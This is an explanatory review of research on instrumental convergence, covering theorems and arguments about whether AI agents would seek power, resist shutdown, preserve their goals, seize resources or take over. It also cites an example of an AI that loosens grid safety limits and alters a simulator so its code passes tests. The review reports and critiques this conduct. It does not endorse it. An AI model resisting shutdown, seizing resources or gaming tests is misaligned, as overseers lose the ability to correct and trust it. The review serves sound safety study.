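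The result depends a great deal on how we choose the random goals, not just "a little", as the commenter admitted. Suppose you want to reach the highest ground you can, and you can check 1,000 spots near your house or, if you have a bicycle, 1,000 spots spread across the country. If every square metre had a random height unrelated to the next, the nearby spots would be as likely to include a very high one as the distant spots, so the bicycle wouldn't help. In a real landscape, the ground near your house is all at roughly the same height, so you have to travel to find a mountain.

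Gallow gives each possible world a random score that is unrelated to the scores of similar worlds. With scores like these, better technology gives his agent no advantage unless it adds plans or makes them more predictable. If similar worlds instead tend to get similar scores, an agent that can change the world more has a better chance of reaching one it likes very much. So Gallow may have failed to find a bias towards technology and resources because of how he drew the scores, not because rational agents have no use for them.

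Other commenters also objected to the assumption that scores are unrelated. One thought the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals was by how often real training would produce them. In reply to a similar complaint, Gallow said he had used the most natural distribution he could think of and had been trying to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis. He asked for any better way to understand the claim that an AI's desires are likely to favour seeking power. This is a reasonable request, since Bostrom's thesis also depends on how possible desires are weighted.

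### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Gallow finds only that an agent with random desires is often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Others make the stronger claim that a rational agent will normally protect its goal, whatever it is. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains the usual reasoning. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It judges the change by its present goal, so it will normally go on wanting paperclips, because that will lead to more of them. But if a more powerful AI captured it and ordered it to change its goal, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing.

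In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that *means-rationality* doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Means-rationality is about taking suitable means to your ends, whether or not those ends are reasonable. They argue that an agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it still has.

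A critic simplified one of Southan and colleagues' examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer wants one. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational.

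The critic replied that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Pressing the button is therefore a necessary means to her present goal, just as buying paint is.

Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that it would normally be irrational to make sure now that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when what you will lack is the goal itself, because by the time you fail to achieve it, it is no longer yours. The critic answered that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and Marian fails to take those means while she still wants the wall to be blue.

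The critic seems to be right about Marian if she wants the wall to end up blue. Whether the argument works for another agent depends on what having a goal means for that agent. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow, but if it drops its goal tonight, it will bake cakes tomorrow. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over its whole life, dropping the goal means it makes ten fewer. If it judges each day only by that day's goal, it loses nothing, because it won't want paperclips tomorrow. Gallow's agents choose by scoring whole histories of the world, so they have a reason to avoid any change of desires that would lead to a history they now score lower.

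Several commenters thought the paper must be about extremely short-sighted agents. Southan denied this, but agreed that anyone looking for a challenge to the argument should examine what it means to have a goal. One commenter worried about AIs that care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi wouldn't have agreed to become someone who wanted to kill, even though he would have had no objection once he had changed.

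Southan's replies make the paper's conclusion quite modest. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it and is usually rational, and denies only that giving it up is *irrational*. He also finds it plausible that the AIs we build will protect their goals, as people often do. But that prediction depends on what those AIs are like, whereas Bostrom's thesis is meant to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

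## Do most goals favour gaining resources and keeping options open?

Gallow's random agent has preferences about every detail of the world, while the machines in Bostrom's examples have much narrower goals. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi is indifferent to what happens to people. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of an indifferent machine and concluded that it would take our resources whenever it gained by doing so, contrary to some writers' hope that such a machine would leave us alone.

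### A region the machine doesn't care about

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the machine chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. The machine scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

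Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a way of getting resources out of a region that pays for itself. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually give it back and then produce more. They prove three results about a machine that has found a cheap lunch:

- If it is indifferent to the region, it loses nothing by taking the lunch.
- If the extra resources would also let it reach a higher total elsewhere than it could reach without them, every one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
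- The same is true if it cares about the region a little, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

The proofs are short. If a plan left the region alone, the machine could reach a higher total by also extracting a net gain of resources there and spending it elsewhere, so the original plan wasn't the best.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The machine can burn a digit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but 1s may count for more in some regions than in others.

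Suppose humans live in a region of four 1s, and the machine's own region has four 0s. If the machine leaves us alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own digits and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns our four digits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s. So if it gives our region no value, it will destroy everything there.

Now suppose the machine gives one point to each 1 in its own region and 0.4 points to each 1 in ours. Leaving us alone is worth 2 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6 points, while burning all our digits is worth 4. The machine therefore burns our digits even though it values the 1s among them. It would spare them only if it valued each 1 in our region at more than half a point.

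These results hold for any goal that meets their conditions, and they don't depend on counting goals. The machine must look for the best plan rather than settle for one that is good enough. Extra resources must also let it achieve something more, which isn't true of a machine that wants one strawberry on one plate and is then satisfied. Gallow's random desires don't meet the conditions either, because an agent that scores every world separately is almost never indifferent to anything. This is one reason his conclusions about resources are so different.

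The general results are also weaker than the toy universe suggests. They imply only that the machine will take some resources from the region, and a single solar panel in the Sahara would count. The machine in the toy universe takes everything because it loses nothing by burning a digit and always has a use for more energy.

### Would it leave us alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would have no need of ours. They reply, as Soares later did about the sun's energy, that a machine could take those resources and ours as well. It would leave ours alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking them, which they find implausible. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and animals on an average square metre contain roughly another 100 million joules.

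They give a similar answer to people who expect machines to trade with us. In their model, a machine trades as long as trade gains it more resources than force would. This incentive may protect us from a machine no stronger than humanity as a whole, but not from one that could easily take our resources.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks indifference alone would keep us safe. It doesn't settle the argument between Soares and Christiano about a machine that cares about us slightly, because we can't learn from the model how much a real machine would gain from taking our resources or how much it would care about us.

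Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result about indifferent machines unsurprising, comparing it to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he doesn't care about their welfare. For machines that do care about us, the result depends on how much they value our region, which the model takes as given. Thorstad expects designers to set that value high, in which case the machine would want to bring resources into our region. He also suggests capping the machine's total utility, or telling it to ignore any action that humans would probably judge catastrophic.

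A machine that places a high value on our region might still act against our preferences. In the toy universe, it changes 0s there into 1s even if we preferred the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and that a machine's preferences are unlikely to match them by accident. But they don't think disaster is inevitable, and they recommend either giving powerful machines the right goals or building machines that don't maximise anything. So they and Thorstad disagree mostly about how hard this would be. In the model, someone can type in a number for how much the machine values us, but nobody knows how to do that to a trained neural network.

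### One way to be off, three ways to be on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what would be best for a machine under most of the goals it could have. They don't assume that the machine is indifferent to anything.

They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves the world to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives as reward each time it visits that state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

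A small example shows how the argument works. A machine can shut down and stay off for ever, or it can stay on and walk into a hallway with doors to a library, a garden and a workshop. From the hallway, it picks one of these rooms and remains there for ever. The machine is perfectly patient, so only the reward for its final state affects its choice.

Suppose we draw the rewards for the four final states independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state then has a one in four chance of being the best. The machine can reach three of them only by staying on, so staying on is the best choice three times in four. The machine has no special preference for survival. Staying on is usually best because it leads to more of the final states.

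We can get the same answer without drawing anything at random. The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. When they claim that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. There are infinitely many reward functions, but each orbit is finite, so we can count its members. And since no orbit has a majority favouring the second action, we don't have to decide how much weight each orbit should get.

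We still have to weight the rearrangements within an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

The general theorem covers much larger worlds. Roughly, if the long-run possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, most reward functions favour the first action, at least for a perfectly patient agent. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, turning left into a ghost might lead to a single "game over" state, while turning right keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour turning right, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

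### Power and patience

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent could earn from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. For a perfectly patient machine, standing in the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

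An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Gaining more power in that example is a detour, like going to a large railway station with trains to more towns when your local station has a direct train to the town you want.

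The machine's chance of staying on also depends on how much it values later rewards. If it valued only the next state's reward, it would compare being off with standing in the hallway. Each would be equally likely to have the higher reward, so the chance of staying on would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues conclude that patient, optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they warn that trained systems are rarely optimal and that real agents usually can't observe the whole state of the world. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

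### Machines that don't find the best option

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to seek power depends on whether an agent is "retargetable", meaning that we could redirect it by changing its settings, such as its rewards. The agent doesn't have to be optimal.

In the smallest example, suppose an arrangement of rewards makes the machine shut down. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the library, the garden or the workshop gives three new arrangements that make it stay on. Different starting arrangements never lead to the same new one, so at least three times as many arrangements make the machine stay on as make it shut down. The same result holds for a careless machine that merely chooses better rooms more often than worse ones. It doesn't hold for a machine that shuts down whatever the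 rewards are.

We can treat training the same way, with the reward function as the setting and the trained agent's behaviour as the result. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where an explorer collects treasure in a dangerous temple. An early algorithm called DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards would have sent it anywhere else.

Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the nearby rooms. It may stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, but if we swap the two rewards, it will learn to go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general. They therefore predict that once these methods are good enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

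They describe part of this as speculation, including the idea that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. Turner, who later criticised counting arguments about scheming, had already argued that reward changes how an agent behaves but doesn't necessarily become what the agent wants. So a result that holds for most reward functions may not hold for most of the goals that agents end up with.

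Another of their examples shows how much depends on what the rewards are for. The explorer starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the rewards are for the actions themselves, four-fifths of the arrangements favour a fatal action. If the rewards are for where the explorer ends up, most arrangements favour the ladder, because much more of the game lies beyond it. Similarly, the argument that most available actions are harmless works for a machine that has preferences among the actions themselves, but not for one that chooses actions because of what they lead to.

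### Useful, pursued and pursued to the point of catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

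Gallow's billion-dollar example shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad adds that the third doesn't follow from the second. Most people sometimes pursue money or influence, but very few want to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most don't find the idea attractive.

The argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems support at most the second. Turner and colleagues mainly prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks these results belong at a later stage of the argument. If we already knew that a machine was trying to disempower us, its resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't switch it off. But that resistance doesn't show that it would try to disempower us.

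He also points out that "power" in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A machine that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. Turner and Tadepalli similarly write that their results aren't worrying if an AI's goals match human interests, and that we might *want* a robot mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the third claim. But a machine that won't let us switch it off could be dangerous even if it has no interest in ruling the world, because switching it off is one of the main ways we could stop its other mistakes. Turner and colleagues gave roughly this warning.

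### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that adding harmless states could reverse the theorem's conclusion. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a network of states that the machine can move around in freely but never leave. All it can do there is something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose we replace the off state in the smallest example with nine such states. There are now 12 possible final states, and only three are outside Dreamland. If we draw the rewards as before, the best state is in Dreamland three-quarters of the time. Most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland, although the library, the garden and the workshop have not changed.

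Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by building a large enough Dreamland and teaching the machine about it. Turner and colleagues could instead reply that a sensible machine would see hardly any difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy with this reply, but he thinks it undermines the theorem, which gets its majority by treating every state as a separate candidate for the highest reward. If we may group the ways of counting sheep together, we need a reason not to group the rooms together as well.

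The dam with 1,000 settings raised the same problem. A defender of the theorem could say that we should count only differences that a goal might plausibly be about, and that the outside world contains many more of these than Dreamland does. That seems reasonable, and it would explain why most of the goals people can think of favour staying on. But this reply relies on an assumption about what goals are normally like, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

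### Would different values have been just as likely?

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging a machine's values tells us much about how it will behave, because a machine acts on the values it has. The argument may be that a machine willing to shut down is lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. Thorstad responds to this with an example about himself.

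He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, and in 18 of them his favourite outcome is a crime. This is the same three in four majority that favoured staying on in the smallest example. That doesn't mean he had only a one in four chance of growing up to be harmless, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others. Listing more crimes he could commit doesn't change that.

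Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. But they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which does give us other information, though specifying one may be hard.

Thorstad expects a superintelligent machine to learn, even from imperfect training, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It would probably learn that *people* think so, but it might not care. His own case is weak evidence that it would, because we know far more about how children turn out than about how powerful machines will. Training may also fix some of a machine's values much more firmly than others. If developers reward it thousands of times for helping people but never put it in a position where nobody could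 stop it, its values in that position may be much less certain.

In the 2024 version of his critique, Thorstad complains that these models describe agents wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. This objection seems less serious, because a reward function can give a very low number to any outcome, including the end of human control. The models therefore allow for machines with a strong preference against that outcome, though they can't be used to estimate how likely we are to get one.

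### What does it take to promote a goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the step from having a goal to having a reason to act. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. In general, you have an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of your goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

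Sharadin argues that we can't assess this premise until we know what "promotes" means. Some philosophical accounts tie promoting a goal to making it more likely, and others to how well an action fits the goal. Sharadin concludes that neither kind supports the premise, though another account might, and that accepting either kind would weaken the case for alarm.

Whether an action promotes a goal depends on which alternative we compare it with. Suppose a machine that wants digits of pi could seize a power station. It would probably get more digits that way than by doing nothing. But it might get fewer than by calculating on the computers it already has, because people might shut it down for attempting the seizure.

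The theorems largely avoid this difficulty because they are about which complete plan is best. Sharadin's objection is a bigger problem for the informal argument, which goes directly from the usefulness of resources to a reason for acquiring them.

Sharadin also observes that philosophers have usually drawn comforting conclusions from reasons that everyone shares. On a common reading, Kant argued that because our abilities are limited, we will all sometimes need help, whatever our goals are. So each of us has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. But someone who never needed help would lack that reason, just as the machine in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no reason to trade once it can take what it wants.

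In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney uses decision theory to set out the idea of instrumental convergence. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he thinks the claim may not help us much in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which of its options offers more power without knowing something about its goals. He finds the claim more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

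For example, suppose a machine could take control of either a bank or a shipyard. Which one gives it more power depends on whether it mostly wants to buy things or build ships, so we can't say which it would choose without knowing its goals. But taking control of everything would give it both, and therefore more power than either one alone, whichever it preferred. It might still not want to if it cared about the people it would have to take them from.

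## How selecting the best plan changes the odds of harm

Suppose a machine compares all its possible plans and carries out the one that scores best. We can infer how likely it is to do harm from the share of its plans that are harmful only if harm is unrelated to score. If harmful plans tend to score higher, a thorough search may well select one, even if nearly all the plans are harmless.

### A million plans

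Suppose a machine has a million possible plans, of which 100 are harmful. The plans' scores follow a normal distribution, and the machine carries out the plan with the highest score. If harm and score are unrelated, every plan is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chosen plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This is the same *k*/*n* result as for the machine with 20 buttons.

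Now suppose that harmful plans score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. There are still only 100 of them, but the chance that the best plan is harmful rises to about 91%.

Only about one harmless plan in 3.5 million scores more than five standard deviations above the harmless average, so we should expect about 0.3 of them. To reach the same score, a harmful plan has to be only two standard deviations above the harmful average. About one in 44 is, so we should expect about 2.3. Above this score, then, we should expect almost eight times as many harmful plans as harmless ones.

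The exact chance is

∫ Φ(*x*)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ × 100 Φ(*x* − 3)⁹⁹ φ(*x* − 3) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below a given value. The first term is the chance that all 999,900 harmless plans score below *x*, and the rest is the probability density for the best harmful plan scoring *x*. Replacing the 3 with other numbers gives the other rows of this table.

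| Average advantage of harmful plans, in standard deviations | Chance that the best plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| −1 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 91% |

In every row, 99.99% of the plans are harmless. The top row shows that selection can also make a machine safer if harmful plans tend to score badly.

The danger also depends on how many plans the machine considers. If it considered only 100 plans, picked at random, the chance that any of them was harmful would be less than 1%. A weak machine could therefore pass a long series of tests even though a stronger machine with the same goal could fail almost every time.

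I made up the advantage of three standard deviations, though, and nobody has measured the real one.

 The case for a large one rests on arguments about what makes plans succeed.

### A random plan that works

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues that a plan that achieves a sufficiently ambitious goal is likely to be harmful. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write down. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present human abilities, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). He claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

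Bensinger gives three reasons why successful plans tend to be dangerous. The project is so hard that a successful plan will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. Finally, humans are both a resource and a threat, as Soares also argued. He thinks the danger comes from the plans themselves, so it doesn't depend on the machine having any particular kind of mind.

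These reasons suggest that takeover plans will be more common among successful plans than among plans in general, but they don't show how much more common. Suppose one random plan in 1,000 includes taking over the world. If plans with a takeover are ten times as likely to succeed as plans without one, about 1% of successful plans will include a takeover. If they are 100,000 times as likely to succeed, about 99% will. Bensinger's conclusion requires something like the larger ratio, but he doesn't estimate what the ratio is.

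The number probably varies between projects. Taking over the world is extremely hard, so it would be a poor way to start a project that a few good laboratories could finish peacefully. Giving more weight to short plans would also count against plans that add a takeover. But a short plan also has little room for precautions, and it might kill people because it contains no instructions to protect them.

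To connect random plans with real AI systems, Bensinger says that current methods are on track to produce something more like a randomly sampled plan than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. Quintin Pope, who wrote the reply to counting arguments with Nora Belrose, objected that you can describe any way of producing plans as random sampling, so what matters is which plans are more likely to come up. He saw no reason to think that weighting plans by length describes SGD, or describes it any better than it describes human learning.

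Another commenter asked whether an AI would be dangerous simply because it chose plans differently from us. Pope answered that people also learn in different ways, without this setting them all disastrously against each other, and that training on human data makes networks learn in somewhat more human ways.

Pope's objection weakens the inference from random plans to AI systems but doesn't refute the claim about random plans. A language model trained on human writing will probably start with the sort of plan that people write, but hardly any of those plans would produce a working brain emulation. The more developers train the model to find plans that work, the more it matters what successful plans have in common.

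### What a goal leaves out

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that Stuart Russell uses the story to warn against machines that take instructions too literally. Gabriel also gives a harmless example. An agent trained to maximise its score in the game *CoastRunners* went in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race.

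*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal does serious damage. In its model, people always prefer more of each of several features of the world, but the features compete for limited resources. A robot has a fixed goal that covers only some of these features, and it keeps changing the world to achieve that goal more fully.

They prove that if the robot ever settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that its goal includes.

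Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and wellbeing each start at 6 (these values are invented), and nothing can fall below zero. The overall value starts at 16. It rises as the system raises revenue and engagement, reaching 20 when all four features are at 5. But the system's goal gives it no reason to stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which brings the overall value down to about 14.1.

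That is worse than where the website started, but it isn't a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more assumptions to show that the damage can be unlimited. The first is that at least one missing feature can fall low enough to do enormous harm. The second is, roughly, that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either physically impossible or very bad.

The result also depends on the features left out of the goal competing with the ones in it. A chess program's goal leaves out almost everything people care about, but the program's moves don't use up our food or air. If the program could also buy computers and electricity to improve its play, the same omissions would matter much more.

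Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the problem. The first is for the robot to keep every feature missing from its goal exactly as it is, so that any progress towards the goal is a real improvement. But it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep replacing the goal as the world changes. This works in the model if the robot doesn't waste resources, change things faster than people can react, or resist having its goal changed.

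### The narrow conditions for human life

To survive, people need breathable air, clean water, food and temperatures within a narrow range. In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky said that the less we trust arguments about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and that almost no such arrangement contains humans. He offered this as an aid to intuition, not as a fully valid argument.

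A simple calculation shows why large changes might be so dangerous. Suppose human survival depends on ten conditions, and a vast project has a 1 in 2 chance of leaving each one within the range we need. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all ten stay within range is 1 in 1,024.

The calculation assumes that the project is large enough to disturb all ten conditions and that whoever runs it makes no effort to protect us. Neither is true of most projects. A machine can design a better battery without changing the atmosphere. The argument therefore links harm to success only for goals that are easier to achieve by changing the world on a huge scale. Under their own assumptions, the theorems about resources give some reason to think that many goals are like this.

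Yudkowsky's remark is also a counting argument, because it treats the future as a random draw from possible arrangements of matter. If a machine left most of the Earth unchanged, the number of other possible arrangements would be irrelevant.

### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that competence is what makes a badly specified goal dangerous. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. But if a superintelligent robot used an untrained network to decide which outcomes were best, and did everything it could to bring them about, the world might become unrecognisable.

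Marklund and colleagues also describe an AI that writes software for a power grid. Its goal is to reduce power cuts and pass regular simulation tests. Most cuts happen because a safety system shuts something down, so the AI loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could correct this fault once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are far too many possible faults to list in advance.

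Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information that designers must put into a goal to make it safe:

information ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. *D* compares the level of performance that counts as safe with the level expected from a machine pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. We divide by *p* because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so they have to identify enough safe ones that the machine can probably achieve at least one.

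Suppose performance counts as safe at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and an arbitrary goal scores 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impossibly large, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them. So the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or almost never achievable.

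The theorem also assumes that you can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Gallow's random desires rest on a similar assumption, which is just as unrealistic here. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but you still can't infer anything about one group from another. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for future work.

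### Choosing from the top one per cent

If the danger comes from always picking the best plan, a machine that picks a merely good one could be safer. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a machine, called a quantiliser. Gabriel describes it as a way to make an agent indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier.

A quantiliser needs a source of plans that we already trust, such as the plans a careful person might write. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q* (say, 1%), and picks one of those at random, with the same relative odds as in the original source.

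Suppose a plan from the trusted source has a probability *e* of being harmful. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are in the top fraction. They make up *e* of the original total, and the top fraction makes up *q* of it, so the chance of picking a harmful plan is *e*/*q*. If some of the harmful plans score too low to make the cut, the chance is smaller. In symbols,

P(harmful | in the top *q*) = P(harmful and in the top *q*) / *q* ≤ *e*/*q*.

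This limit holds no matter how strongly harm and score are related. The table applies it to the million plans above, where *e* is 1 in 10,000 and harmful plans score three standard deviations higher on average.

| Fraction of plans kept (*q*) | Limit on the chance of harm (*e*/*q*) | Approximate chance of harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.096% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.75% |
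| 0.1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 22% |
| the best plan only | none | 91% |

Once *q* is as small as *e*, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. With *q* at 1%, the chance of harm is less than a hundredth of that of a machine that always picks the best plan. That chance would still be too high for a machine that made many choices, because after 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one harmful plan would be about 53%.

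The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of *e*. If the trusted plans are ten times as likely to be harmful as we think, the limit is ten times as high. A plan that is safe when a person carries it out might not be safe when a much faster machine does.

A quantiliser can also make a good plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted source, so it is bad at anything that source hardly ever achieves. If one trusted plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* at 1% has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing such a plan. To make a cure likely, *q* would have to be close to one in a billion, and the limit would then give no useful protection against harmful plans unless they were even rarer than that. So quantilisers are much better suited to doing ordinary tasks well than to the kind of project Bensinger has in mind.

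Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some goal, optimised to a limited extent, would leave designers better off than when they started, however little information they can supply. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it. Developers already limit optimisation when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, or stop its training early.

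### Are AI systems' mistakes consistent?

All of this matters less if real AI systems don't reliably pursue any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose you weigh a 100-gram bar of chocolate several times. If your scales always show 110 grams, the error is all bias. If they show 90 grams half the time and 110 grams the other half, the average is right and the error is all variance. The average squared error is 100 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

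The researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, although they were about as accurate.

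The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

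"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A blog post about the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper rests part of its case on a counting argument that systems which optimise a fixed objective have measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems, meaning that a system drawn at random would almost certainly not be one. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems which produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet developers have built them. The counting argument makes the same mistake as inferring from the rarity of friendly minds that nobody will build one. Developers are trying hard to make systems that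 can pursue a task for a long time.

RobertM also objects to the measure itself. A model that rarely makes mistakes can have a very high error-incoherence if those few mistakes are random, while a rock has none because it always does the same thing. He adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones, and that a small model's failure to follow the imitated program shows a lack of ability, not a different goal.

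In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points and said that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, which is one meaning of "coherence".

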